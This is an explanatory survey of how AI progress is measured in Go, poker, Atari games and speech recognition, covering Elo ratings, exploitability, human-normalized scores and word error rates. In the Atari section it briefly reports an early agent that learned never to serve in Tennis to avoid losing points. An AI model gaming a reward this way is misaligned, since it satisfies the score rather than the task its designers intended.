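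At one stone a year, AlphaGo's lead over the other programs of 2015 equaled four or five years of progress, or about three at the faster pace of 2008 to 2012. The version that beat Lee Sedol gained roughly another 600 points, which brings the total lead to almost eight stones. All of these leads amount to less than the ten years at which AI Impacts starts reporting discontinuities. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5185 would put it about 14 stones above Crazy Stone, or about 12 years ahead of trend in late 2017, but this applies a conversion meant for amateurs to play far above human strength.

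The apparent size of the jump also depends on the starting point. Zen's win over Takemiya in 2012 implied a level of 5.5, and a gain of one stone a year from there reaches 9, the level of a top professional, in September 2015. Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo six months later. A match win only sets a minimum for the program's strength, so AlphaGo was probably above the long trend by then, but much of the apparent leap made up for three years of slow progress.

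Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI techniques and yet broke the trend in Go, so a smooth series of inventions need not produce a smooth curve of ability. The passage is collected in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, on Issa Rice's wiki.

An alternative explanation for the jump is that AlphaGo had far more hardware and effort behind it than earlier Go programs. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of those. AlphaGo had Google's money, 20 authors on its first paper and more than a thousand processors in its match against Fan Hui.

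Hardware during play explains only part of the jump, though the new method was worth much less without it. Moving from one machine to the large cluster added 250 points, about one stone, and earlier tests had also found diminishing gains from extra simulations. MoGo had 3,200 processor cores in 2008 and still needed a nine-stone handicap. Without its networks, AlphaGo was weaker than Crazy Stone, even though AlphaGo ran on more processors. With its networks but only one GPU instead of eight, AlphaGo's rating fell to 2181, only about a stone above Crazy Stone.

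Once DeepMind had published its method, the much smaller team behind Zen matched most of AlphaGo's improvement. In 2015 Zen still needed a four-stone handicap against professionals. By August 2016, after its developers had added a value network, it held 8 dan on KGS using two processors and four graphics cards, according to the forum thread *Zen19K 8d* (2016). Later that year, on a somewhat larger machine, it won one of three games against Cho Chikun without a handicap.

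AlphaGo Zero beat the Lee Sedol version with 4 of Google's AI chips against 48, so it needed far less hardware to play, but its training still took a lot of computing power. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, playing them one after another would take over 12 years, so about 1,500 games were running at once. The case for a better method is strong, but we cannot tell from the Go record how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the computing power used in training.

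### What people expected

In August 2010, a contributor to the forum thread *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* wrote, "I think John Tromp's money is safe," referring to a coming match between Tromp, an amateur of 1 or 2 dan, and a leading program. Tromp won 4–0 that December, as the contributor expected, but he lost the rematch against Zen 3–1 in January 2012.

Forecasts of when a program would beat a professional were less accurate. Silver and colleagues cite earlier writers, the latest from 2014, who believed a program was at least a decade away from beating a professional without a handicap, but the first such win came in 2015. Extending the trend of one stone a year from 2012 would have given a much closer date.

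### Weaknesses of superhuman programs

Go programs still had exploitable habits after they surpassed the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program that builds on AlphaGo Zero's method. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it was poor at ordinary Go. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe until it was too late to save. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

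Attempts to fix this weakness have only partly worked. Tseng and colleagues tried training on such positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different network design in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defence. An Elo rating averages over the opponents a program has met, so even a program with a very high rating can lose to a strategy that none of them tried.

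## Poker, measured by distance from perfect play and by matches

In some forms of poker, researchers can calculate how much a program would lose to the best possible opponent. Unlike an Elo rating, this measure has a fixed zero, because a perfect player in a two-player game loses nothing on average.

Most of this research uses Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. A player can give up the hand (fold), match the latest bet (call), or increase it (raise). Bet sizes are fixed in limit hold'em, while in no-limit hold'em players can bet any amount up to all their chips.

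### Hidden cards and perfect play

The best move in poker, unlike in chess, depends on both the current position and what the player would have done with other cards. If a player bets only with the strongest hands, each bet reveals a strong hand and opponents fold. A good player therefore has to bet with some weak hands too, in the right proportion.

Chess-style search fails in poker. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with rock, paper, scissors in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent picks each option a third of the time. All three moves appear to be worth zero, so the program may as well play rock every time. A real opponent could then switch to paper and win every game.

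A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In the equilibrium for rock, paper, scissors, both players choose each option a third of the time. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, as long as the players take turns in any favourable seat. It also cannot win on average at rock, paper, scissors, but in poker it profits from opponents' mistakes.

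Exploitability is how much worse a strategy does against its best possible opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. For example, a player might choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25 points a game. The same strategy breaks even against an equilibrium player, so even a very long match against one would not reveal the weakness.

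Poker researchers measure both exploitability and match results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand, and in the two-player game the other player puts in half as much. A player who always folds alternately loses 1,000 and 500 mbb, or 750 on average. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable margin.

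### Counterfactual regret minimization

The leading programs compute their strategies with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which dates from 2007. It builds on a rule called regret matching. After each round, the program works out what each option would have earned, subtracts the average earnings of its current mix of options, and adds the difference to a running total called the option's regret. In the next round, it chooses only among options with positive regret, in proportion to that regret.

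Here are three rounds of rock, paper, scissors, where a win counts +1 and a loss −1. Each group of three numbers is in that order.

| Round | Probabilities | Opponent plays | Each option would earn | Average for the mix | Total regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | paper | −1, 0, +1 | 0 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | rock | 0, +1, −1 | −1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | scissors | +1, −1, 0 | −2/3 | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 |

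All three regrets are equal, so the program returns to a probability of one third for each option in round 4. The probabilities keep changing from round to round, but if both players learn this way, their average probabilities over many rounds approach the equilibrium.

CFR applies the rule at every decision point in a game. A decision point consists of what the player can see: their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. The procedure is as follows:

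1. Two copies of the program start with random play.
2. At each decision point, the program calculates what every available action would earn if both copies followed their current strategies from there.
3. It weights these values by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead to that point, leaving out the player's own earlier choices. This makes the values counterfactual: they describe what would happen if the player had tried to get there.
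4. It updates the regrets and the probabilities.
5. It repeats this many times and averages the strategies.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average approaches a Nash equilibrium.

### Solved games, Polaris and Cepheus

The earliest method for solving poker games listed every complete plan a player could follow. It fails even on Leduc, a toy game with six cards and 288 decision points, which has more than 10^86 such plans. In 2005, researchers used a better formulation to solve a simplified hold'em game with 3.9 million decision points. CFR raised the record to 38 billion in 2012 and to 13.8 trillion in 2015, when researchers nearly solved full two-player limit hold'em. The record grew about 3.5 million-fold in ten years, doubling about every five and a half months, partly because of larger computers.

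Polaris, from the University of Alberta, played professionals at limit hold'em. To reduce the effect of luck, two human teammates played it separately, and each received the cards that Polaris held against the other. In one 2008 match, Mark Newhouse won $251,500 while his teammate IJay Palansky lost $307,500. Much of each result was luck, but combined they left Polaris $56,000 ahead.

The humans narrowly beat Polaris in 2007. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports that Phil Laak and Ali Eslami finished $395 ahead after 3,990 hands, about 10 mbb a hand, with no statistically significant difference in skill. In 2008 an improved Polaris won three matches, lost two and drew one. Harris (2008) reports in *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* that it could now recognise common human strategies and switch its own to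 counter them. The results in the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* add up to a Polaris lead of $195,000 over about 6,000 hands, or 33 mbb a hand.

Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, calls this the first computer victory over professionals in a meaningful poker match, but the result is statistically weak. Results in limit hold'em have a standard deviation of about five big blinds per hand, so 6,000 ordinary hands would leave a 95% margin of error of about 127 mbb. Even if the duplicate cards halved that margin, Polaris's lead could have been luck.

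In January 2015 the Alberta group announced Cepheus, a program that plays two-player limit hold'em almost perfectly. It used CFR+, a variant of CFR that resets negative regrets to zero, so an option that did badly early can be chosen again as soon as it does well. In the table above, CFR+ would have given rock a probability of one quarter in round 3 instead of zero. The computation took 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each, about 900 core-years, and reached an exploitability of 0.986 mbb.

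The group had set 1 mbb as the threshold for calling the game essentially solved. Imagine a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. In one such lifetime out of 20, bad luck would cost the opponent at least

1.64 × 5,000 / √61,000,000 ≈ 1.05 mbb per hand

which is more than the total advantage against Cepheus. A lifetime of play could therefore fail to show that the strategy is imperfect. No chess or Go rating supports a comparable statement, because nobody knows how far the best engines are from perfect play.

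Exploitability also showed that earlier gains in match results did not always bring programs closer to perfect play. The best programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran from 2006 to 2018, beat each other by tiny margins, but their exploitability varied widely when a faster method made it measurable in 2011. Alberta's 2009 entry lost less to Cepheus than the previous version did, yet it was more exploitable. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) reports a similar case in Leduc, where a program lost only 0.72 points a game to a nearly perfect opponent, but specially trained opponents could win a combined 4.46 from the two seats.

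### Taking luck out of short matches

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^160 decision points, far too many for the method behind Cepheus. Programs therefore used abstraction, treating similar hands as identical and considering only a few bet sizes. One of them, Claudico, lost to professionals in 2015 by a large margin, 91 mbb a hand. However, Moravčík and colleagues note that even the 80,000 hands of that match may not be enough to separate luck from skill.

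*AIVAT* (2016) introduced a way to get more information from each hand. It removes luck by comparing what happened with everything that could have happened:

corrected result = actual result − estimated value of what happened + average estimated value of all the possibilities

Suppose a program bets a quarter of the time in some situation and otherwise checks, which means betting nothing. It estimates that betting is worth 200 chips and checking 100, a weighted average of 125. It bets and goes on to win 260. The corrected result is 260 − 200 + 125 = 185 chips. Over many hands, the amounts subtracted and added cancel out even if the estimates are poor, so the correction does not favour either side, although poor estimates remove less luck.

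The correction works for the cards and the program's own random choices, whose probabilities are known, but not for human decisions. The method also averages over other hands the program could have held, since the opponent can't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists the matches of DeepStack and Pluribus among the method's landmark uses.

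In its first tests, AIVAT cut the standard deviation to about a third, so a match needed about a tenth as many hands. The benefit depends on how good the estimates are. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a 68% reduction for a small program, while DeepStack's own estimates gave an 85% reduction, equivalent to playing about 44 times as many hands.

### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

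Three programs then beat professionals at no-limit hold'em. The first two played one opponent at a time and Pluribus played at tables of six.

| Match | Hands | Win rate (mbb per hand) | Uncertainty | Computing during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, late 2016 | 44,852 | 486 | more than 20 standard errors from zero | one graphics card |
| Libratus, January 2017 | 120,000 | 147 | P = 0.0002 | 100 processors |
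| Pluribus against five humans, 2019 | 10,000 | 48 | standard error 25 | two processors |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one human, 2019 | 10,000 | 33 | standard error 15 | two processors per copy |

DeepStack, from Alberta and two Czech universities, runs CFR on the next few actions each time it has to act, instead of storing a strategy for the whole game. At the end of this search, a neural network takes the probabilities of both players' possible hands and estimates what each hand is worth. It needs those probabilities because the value of a poker position depends on which hands the players are likely to hold, whereas a chess program can give a position a single value.

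DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries. Only 11 of them finished the 3,000 hands requested, and it beat those 11 by 394 mbb a hand. DeepStack's higher win rate does not show that it was stronger than Libratus, Brown and Sandholm's program. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm point out that the four professionals who lost to Libratus specialised in the two-player game, while DeepStack's opponents did not.

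Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in no-limit hold'em, but local best response can give a lower bound. Against this technique, three leading older programs could lose between 3,302 and 4,675 mbb a hand, at least four times as much as a player who folds every hand. The technique found no weakness in DeepStack and lost to it by more than 350 mbb a hand. This is good evidence of a large improvement, but a stronger attack might still find a weakness.

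Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, started with what Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint, a strategy precomputed for a simplified version of the game. From the third betting round on, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the current situation. Each night it worked out responses to bet sizes that its human opponents had used often and the blueprint lacked, so it improved during the match.

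Detailed calculations during play greatly improved Libratus's results. The blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the previous leading program, by 8 ± 15 mbb a hand, while the version with real-time calculation won by 63 ± 28. Recalculating after unexpected bets reduced exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb in a smaller poker game where it can be computed. Libratus used about 25 million core-hours in total, including 13 million for experiments and evaluation and 6 million for the blueprint, according to Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus*.

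Pluribus used 12,400 core-hours to compute its blueprint, the strategy it prepared before play, which would have cost about $144 in cloud computing at 2019 prices. AlphaGo, by comparison, used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs during its match against Lee Sedol. Pluribus saved most of its computation by searching only a limited distance ahead. At the end of each search, it let every player choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint, or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. A predictable plan, like always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, then scores poorly because opponents can choose a continuation that beats it.

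Pluribus's results are less certain than Libratus's. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives Pluribus's win rate against five humans as 47.7 mbb. This is significant in the paper's one-sided test (P = 0.028), but the usual two-sided 95% interval runs from about −1 to 97. The interval for the one-human matches is about 4 to 62. Both results favor Pluribus, and together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

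Pluribus also has no guarantee like the one for two-player poker. With three or more players, an equilibrium only ensures that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. If two opponents change at once, a player who sticks to the equilibrium can lose. There may also be many equilibria, and strategies taken from different ones may not form an equilibrium together. In Brown and Sandholm's example, players choose places on a ring and try to be as far from each other as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so players who each pick one independently will probably end up unevenly spaced. CFR isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium in games with three or more players. The evidence for Pluribus is therefore its win rate against the professionals it played, much like a rating.

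### Language models at poker

After Pluribus, Noam Brown told Scientific American, in *Humans Fold*, that six-player poker had been "the final milestone" and that his team would move on. Poker has since become a test for general-purpose language models. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against their company's poker program, which had beaten Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 194 mbb a hand over 150,000 hands.

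GPT-4 lost 1,362 mbb a hand, about twice as much as a player who always folded. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb a hand. This is a fast improvement over two years and nine months for systems playing without poker tools. GPT-5.3 still misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit.

Because the company's program plays close to an equilibrium and does not adapt to its opponents, the test mainly detects actions that lose money even against a fixed strategy. It misses errors like the one in the lopsided rock, paper, scissors example, where every action is reasonable but the proportions are wrong. Provost and colleagues found that the models' bets reveal a lot about their cards, so an opponent who adapted could probably win considerably more than 160 mbb a hand from GPT-5.3.

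*PokerSkill* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and two Claude Opus models a written library of poker advice, with software that selected the relevant parts for each decision. It reports expert-level play without extra training, based on at least 5,000 hands per model against the same program, so the result has the same limitation. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 a hand, or around $1,500 for 5,000 hands, which is roughly ten times the cost of computing Pluribus's blueprint.

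## Atari scores relative to a human player

Researchers use the Atari benchmark to test a single learning method on dozens of old video games, comparing its score in each game with a human player's. By contrast, the programs that mastered chess, Go and poker mostly came from teams that had picked one game in advance.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

The Atari 2600 is a home console from 1977 with 128 bytes of working memory and over 500 games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented free software that runs these games on a modern computer and connects them to a learning program. The program receives the screen 60 times a second, chooses among 18 joystick actions, and receives any change in the game score. The games are varied, and their designers had no stake in AI research, so they did not tailor the games to a particular method.

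Learning from such a score is called reinforcement learning. The program, or agent, tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Nobody tells it which action was right, and the reward may arrive long after the action that produced it.

Bellemare and colleagues tuned some early learning agents on five games and tested them on 50 others. In 40 of the 55 games, the agents did better than trivial strategies such as acting at random. In Tennis, the best policy was never to serve, which avoided losing points. Tree search, which could try out moves in a saved copy of the game, did much better. It scored 290,700 in Asterix, where the best learner scored 987, but took about 15 seconds to choose each action. Most later research focused on agents that learn without access to a perfect copy of the game.

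### A worked score

A thousand points may be excellent in one game and poor in another. Researchers therefore rescale each game so that random play is 0% and a chosen human is 100%:

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) tested DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) on seven games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, random play scored 1.2, the human 31 and DQN 168. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human is 100%, DQN's normalized score is (168 − 1.2) / (31 − 1.2), or about 560%. The human figures are median scores after around two hours of practice at each game.

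| Game | Random | Human | DQN | Human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

DQN's mean score across the seven games is 143%, although it did worse than the human in four of them. Without Breakout, the mean would be 73%. The median is 53% and the worst score is 6%, so the results can look superhuman, mediocre or very poor depending on which figure is reported.

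### How the deep Q-network learns

DQN takes the last four frames as input, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels. For each available action, it estimates the future reward from taking that action and playing well afterwards. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks a random one in case it leads to more reward.

Each step gives the network a slightly better estimate to learn from:

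target = reward received + discount × highest estimate for the next screen

The discount is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left in Breakout is 5.0 points. The agent moves left and earns one point, and the highest estimate for the next screen is 4.5. With a discount of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 4.5, or about 5.46, so training raises the 5.0 estimate slightly. Over many updates, rewards come to affect the estimates for the earlier actions that led to them.

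Successive frames are nearly identical, so they are poor training data if the network learns from them in order. DQN instead stores its last million steps and trains on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay. The 2015 version also computes its targets with a copy of the network that changes only periodically, so the targets do not shift with every update.

The team trained a separate network for each game but kept the method and almost all settings the same. The only exception in 2013 was Space Invaders, where DQN acted on every third frame instead of the usual fourth because the blinking lasers were invisible at the usual rate. During training, DQN counts every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, which stabilises learning but hides the difference between small and large rewards.

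By 2015 DeepMind had extended the test to 49 games. DQN beat earlier learning methods in 43 of them and reached more than 75% of the human tester's level in over half (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015, *From Pixels to Actions*). In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through the wall so the ball would bounce behind it.

### Rainbow and its six additions

Over the next two years, researchers found many ways to improve DQN. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six of them:

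- Double Q-learning uses one network to choose the best next action and another to value it, which reduces overestimation.
- Prioritized replay trains more often on steps that the network predicted badly.
- A dueling network separates the value of the situation from the advantage of each action.
- Multi-step learning adds up several actual rewards (three steps' worth in Rainbow) before relying on an estimate.
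- Distributional learning predicts the whole range of possible future scores instead of their average.
- Noisy networks contain adjustable randomness that makes the agent try new actions.

The team tested the agents on 57 games, both from the normal start after a short random delay and from positions that human players had reached.

| Agent | Median, normal start | Median, human positions |
|---|---|---|
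| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| Double DQN | 117% | 110% |
| Noisy DQN | 118% | 102% |
| Prioritized double DQN | 140% | 128% |
| Dueling double DQN | 151% | 117% |
| Distributional DQN | 164% | 125% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

Rainbow's median score fell by almost a third when games started from positions taken from human play, which suggests that the agent relied partly on situations familiar from its own games. It still had the highest median under both starting rules.

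The benefits of Rainbow's additions to DQN overlapped. Removing prioritized replay or multi-step learning lowered the median score most, while removing double Q-learning or the dueling network hardly changed it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the parts can interact differently on smaller benchmarks. Rainbow also learned much faster than DQN, matching DQN's final median after 7 million frames of a 200-million-frame training run.

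### Distributed agents and MuZero

The next large gains came with far more practice. Distributed agents such as Ape-X and R2D2 play many copies of a game at once and send the experience to a central learner. R2D2 also has a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which extended AlphaZero's kind of tree search to games whose rules it is not given. One part of its network turns the screen into an internal summary. A second part predicts the reward and the next summary from a summary and a possible action. A third suggests actions and estimates future reward. MuZero can therefore search ahead without running the real game. The summaries only need to support these predictions, so MuZero does not have to predict every pixel.

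At 60 frames a second, the training data in Schrittwieser and colleagues' comparison correspond to these amounts of play per game:

| Agent | Frames per game | Playing time | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 200 million | 39 days | 231% | – |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 39 days | 731% | 2,169% |
| Ape-X | 22.8 billion | 12 years | 434% | 1,696% |
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 20 years | 1,921% | 4,025% |
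| MuZero | 20 billion | 11 years | 2,041% | 4,999% |

R2D2's median score was about eight times Rainbow's, but it used almost 190 times as many frames. MuZero Reanalyze, which revisits old games with its latest network, is a better guide to improvement in method because it tripled Rainbow's median with the same number of frames. Even that comparison leaves out computing power. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) found that Atari papers often report it only in part.

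Search during play mattered much less for MuZero in Atari than in Go. Its scores levelled off at around 100 simulations per decision, and it played well with just one.

### Why Montezuma's Revenge stayed near zero

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a labyrinth, and an agent may need hundreds of actions to earn its first points. Until then, every reward is zero. If the network's estimates are also zero, DQN's target is 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0, so the network has nothing to learn from.

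Random exploration is unlikely to help. If an agent had to pick the right one of 18 actions ten times in a row, random play would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. In the real game, each step is easier to get right because several actions often have the same effect, but the required sequence is much longer.

In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) addressed the rare rewards in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye by starting the agent's practice from points in recorded human games. This substantially improved results in both games, but it gave the agent help that the standard test did not allow.

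A more general solution was to reward curiosity. DeepMind's Never Give Up agent received a bonus for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen, both in the current game and over its whole training. The bonus helped in games that required exploration but could distract the agent in others. In Surround, where one snake tries to trap another, Never Give Up did no better than random play, while R2D2 achieved the best possible score.

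### Agent57 and the worst games

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human baseline in all 57 Atari games. The agent builds on an earlier one, Never Give Up, and learns 32 ways of playing that differ in how much weight they give to novelty and to long-term reward. A controller mostly selects those that have recently scored best in the current game. This lets the agent explore widely in some games and concentrate on points in others.

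Agent57 passed the human in 51 games within 5 billion frames. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play. Each missed gate in Skiing adds a five-second penalty, but the agent receives its reward only at the end of the run, so it is hard to tell which actions led to penalties. The human score was also close to optimal. Random play scores −17,098, the human −4,337 and an optimal run −3,272, so the highest possible normalized score is 108%.

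Badia and colleagues' comparison gives slightly higher averages for R2D2 and MuZero than the 2019 paper:

| Measure | MuZero | R2D2 | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 4,622% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 1,936% | 1,933% |
| 5th percentile of games | 0.03% | 50% | 117% |
| Mean with each game capped at 100% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Games above the human | 51 | 52 | 57 |

MuZero has the highest mean and median, yet it learned almost nothing in its weakest games. Its score of 27,469% in Beam Rider adds about 482 percentage points to its mean, while raising its Venture score from zero to human level would add less than two. Once an agent is far above the human in most games, the median doesn't reflect its scores in the few where it fails. Agent57's achievement shows up only in the last three rows of the table.

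### Learning from two hours of play

Mnih and colleagues reported that their human player practiced for two hours. Agent57 needed about 180,000 times as much practice at Skiing, so later researchers tried to reach good scores with less experience.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, a descendant of Agent57 that reduced the experience needed to reach human-level scores from 78 billion frames to 390 million, or about 75 days of play. In Alien, MEME scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored 3,100 after a billion. But Agent57 reached about 253,000 after 90 billion frames, compared with MEME's 84,000 after one billion.

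A much stricter benchmark allows only 100,000 actions per game. Each action lasts four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. *CURL* (2020) describes a version of Rainbow with settings tuned for this limit. In 2021 EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, achieved a median score above the human level across the benchmark's 26 games.

Two hours of play are still not equivalent for a program and a person. Kumaran and Hassabis point out that a new Breakout player already knows how a ball bounces off a wall. The program has to learn that from pixels, so matching a person's practice time is a demanding target. Low-data scores also need a separate curve, because a drop from Agent57's thousands of percent to about 100% would otherwise look like a decline.

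### Which human, which rules and how many runs

The choice of human player can greatly change a relative score. In Seaquest, the beginner used by Bellemare and colleagues scored 156, while the player in Mnih and colleagues' paper scored 28,010. DQN's score of 1,705 is more than 3,000% on the scale set by the beginner and 6% on the scale set by the other player.

Even the stronger player scored far below the best human players. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde collected world records for 58 games in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) and found that the median record was about 4,400% on the usual human-normalized scale. Measured against those records, Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.2%, and Rainbow beat the record in only two games.

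One objection to comparing agents with human records is that record holders played for hours, while tests usually stopped the agents after 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues removed that limit, but Rainbow still beat only three records under their stricter rules. Badia and colleagues make a better defence of the usual human baseline. They accept that it may underestimate what people can do and treat it as a mark of reasonable performance. That standard is useful for finding games an agent cannot play at all, but it does not justify calling an agent superhuman.

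Evaluation rules also varied between papers. Some researchers stopped each game after five minutes and others after 30, and the longer limit can multiply the score by six in games where the agent never dies. Some gave the agent a signal during training when it lost a life, or removed useless joystick actions. The original environment was also completely predictable, so an agent could memorise a winning sequence. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommended common rules, including "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action and so disrupt memorised sequences.

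When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under these rules, its median score relative to the world records fell from 4.20% to 2.61%. Rainbow still beat DQN by 1.8 points when both followed the same rules, but the drop was almost as large as that lead. Comparisons between papers that use different rules can therefore be badly wrong.

Chance is harder to account for. Each training run depends on a random seed, a number that determines its random choices. Toromanoff and colleagues used one seed for the full set of games and five for a subset of 14, because one run through all 61 games took about a year on a single GPU. Badia and colleagues used six seeds for Agent57 and three for most of the agents they compared it with. They then reported the highest average reached during training, so a lucky peak could raise the score.

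Combining results from 57 games removes some of this luck, so the rise in the median score from 79% to 223% is unlikely to be due to chance. Claims about individual games are much weaker. For example, MEME scored 87,793 ± 104,612 in Bank Heist. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) counts this as breaking the human record of 82,058, although the uncertainty is larger than the score.

### Atari in 2025 and 2026

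The usual human baseline has been of little use for measuring progress since 2020, at least for agents with unlimited practice. World records are a harder target. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists records for all 57 games, and *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) counts the games in which an agent matches or beats them. In the first ten games alphabetically, *Learnable Behavior Control* credits both Agent57 and its own agent with three records, though its agent used 1 billion frames and Agent57 used 100 billion. The newer agent scored 999,999 in Asterix, one point short of the record.

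By 2026, textbooks covered DQN and Agent57 as history. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes DQN's ability to choose joystick actions from pixels as a major achievement, but notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

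## Speech recognition error rates in public evaluations

Public evaluations score a speech recogniser by how closely its transcript of a recording matches one made by people. On recorded telephone conversations, the best error rates fell from 43% in 1995 to 5.8% in 2016, when Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional transcribers. IBM then measured the error rate of human transcribers again and disputed Microsoft's claim.

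### Word error rate

Scoring software lines up a system's output with a reference transcript, leaving as few mismatches as possible, and counts three kinds of error:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

Suppose someone says "and then it was really cold in the old house":

| Spoken | and | then | it | was | really | cold | in | – | the | old | house |
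|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | and | then | – | is | really | cold | in | in | the | old | mouse |

The system missed "it", got "was" and "house" wrong, and added a second "in". These four errors in ten spoken words give a word error rate of 40%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. All words have equal weight, so missing "not" raises the rate as much as missing "the".

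A system's measured error rate also depends on the reference transcript. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a linguist correct the transcripts of this well-known telephone speech test. Most of the changes concerned contractions such as "I'm", which the official software had always split into two words. The corrections cut one IBM system's error rate from 4.4% to 2.7% without any change in its output.

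### From read sentences to telephone calls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began running shared speech recognition tests in the late 1980s, using DARPA-funded recordings. As systems got good at one kind of speech, NIST moved on to a harder kind. The table combines results from *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) with broadcast news figures from *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998).

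| Kind of speech | Best machine error rates | People |
|---|---|---|
| Read queries to a naval database, 1,000-word vocabulary | about 20%, falling to 3.6% in roughly four years | 0.1% |
| Read business news, unlimited vocabulary | 6.6% with a good microphone, about 24% with a cheap one (1995) | 0.4% and 0.8% |
| Broadcast news | 16.2% in 1997, 13.5% in 1998 | – |
| Telephone conversations | about 67% at first, then 43% | 4% |

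The human error rates are rough. The rate for naval queries comes from a single listener, who missed three of 2,561 words, and the rates for business news come from majority votes among three listeners.

NIST's *Speech to Text* plots error rates from 1988 to 2003 on a logarithmic scale from 1% to 100%, with a separate curve for each of several kinds of speech. Joining the curves into one line would wrongly suggest that speech recognition got much worse in the early 1990s. The recogniser with the 67% error rate on telephone conversations was also among the best at transcribing newspaper sentences read aloud.

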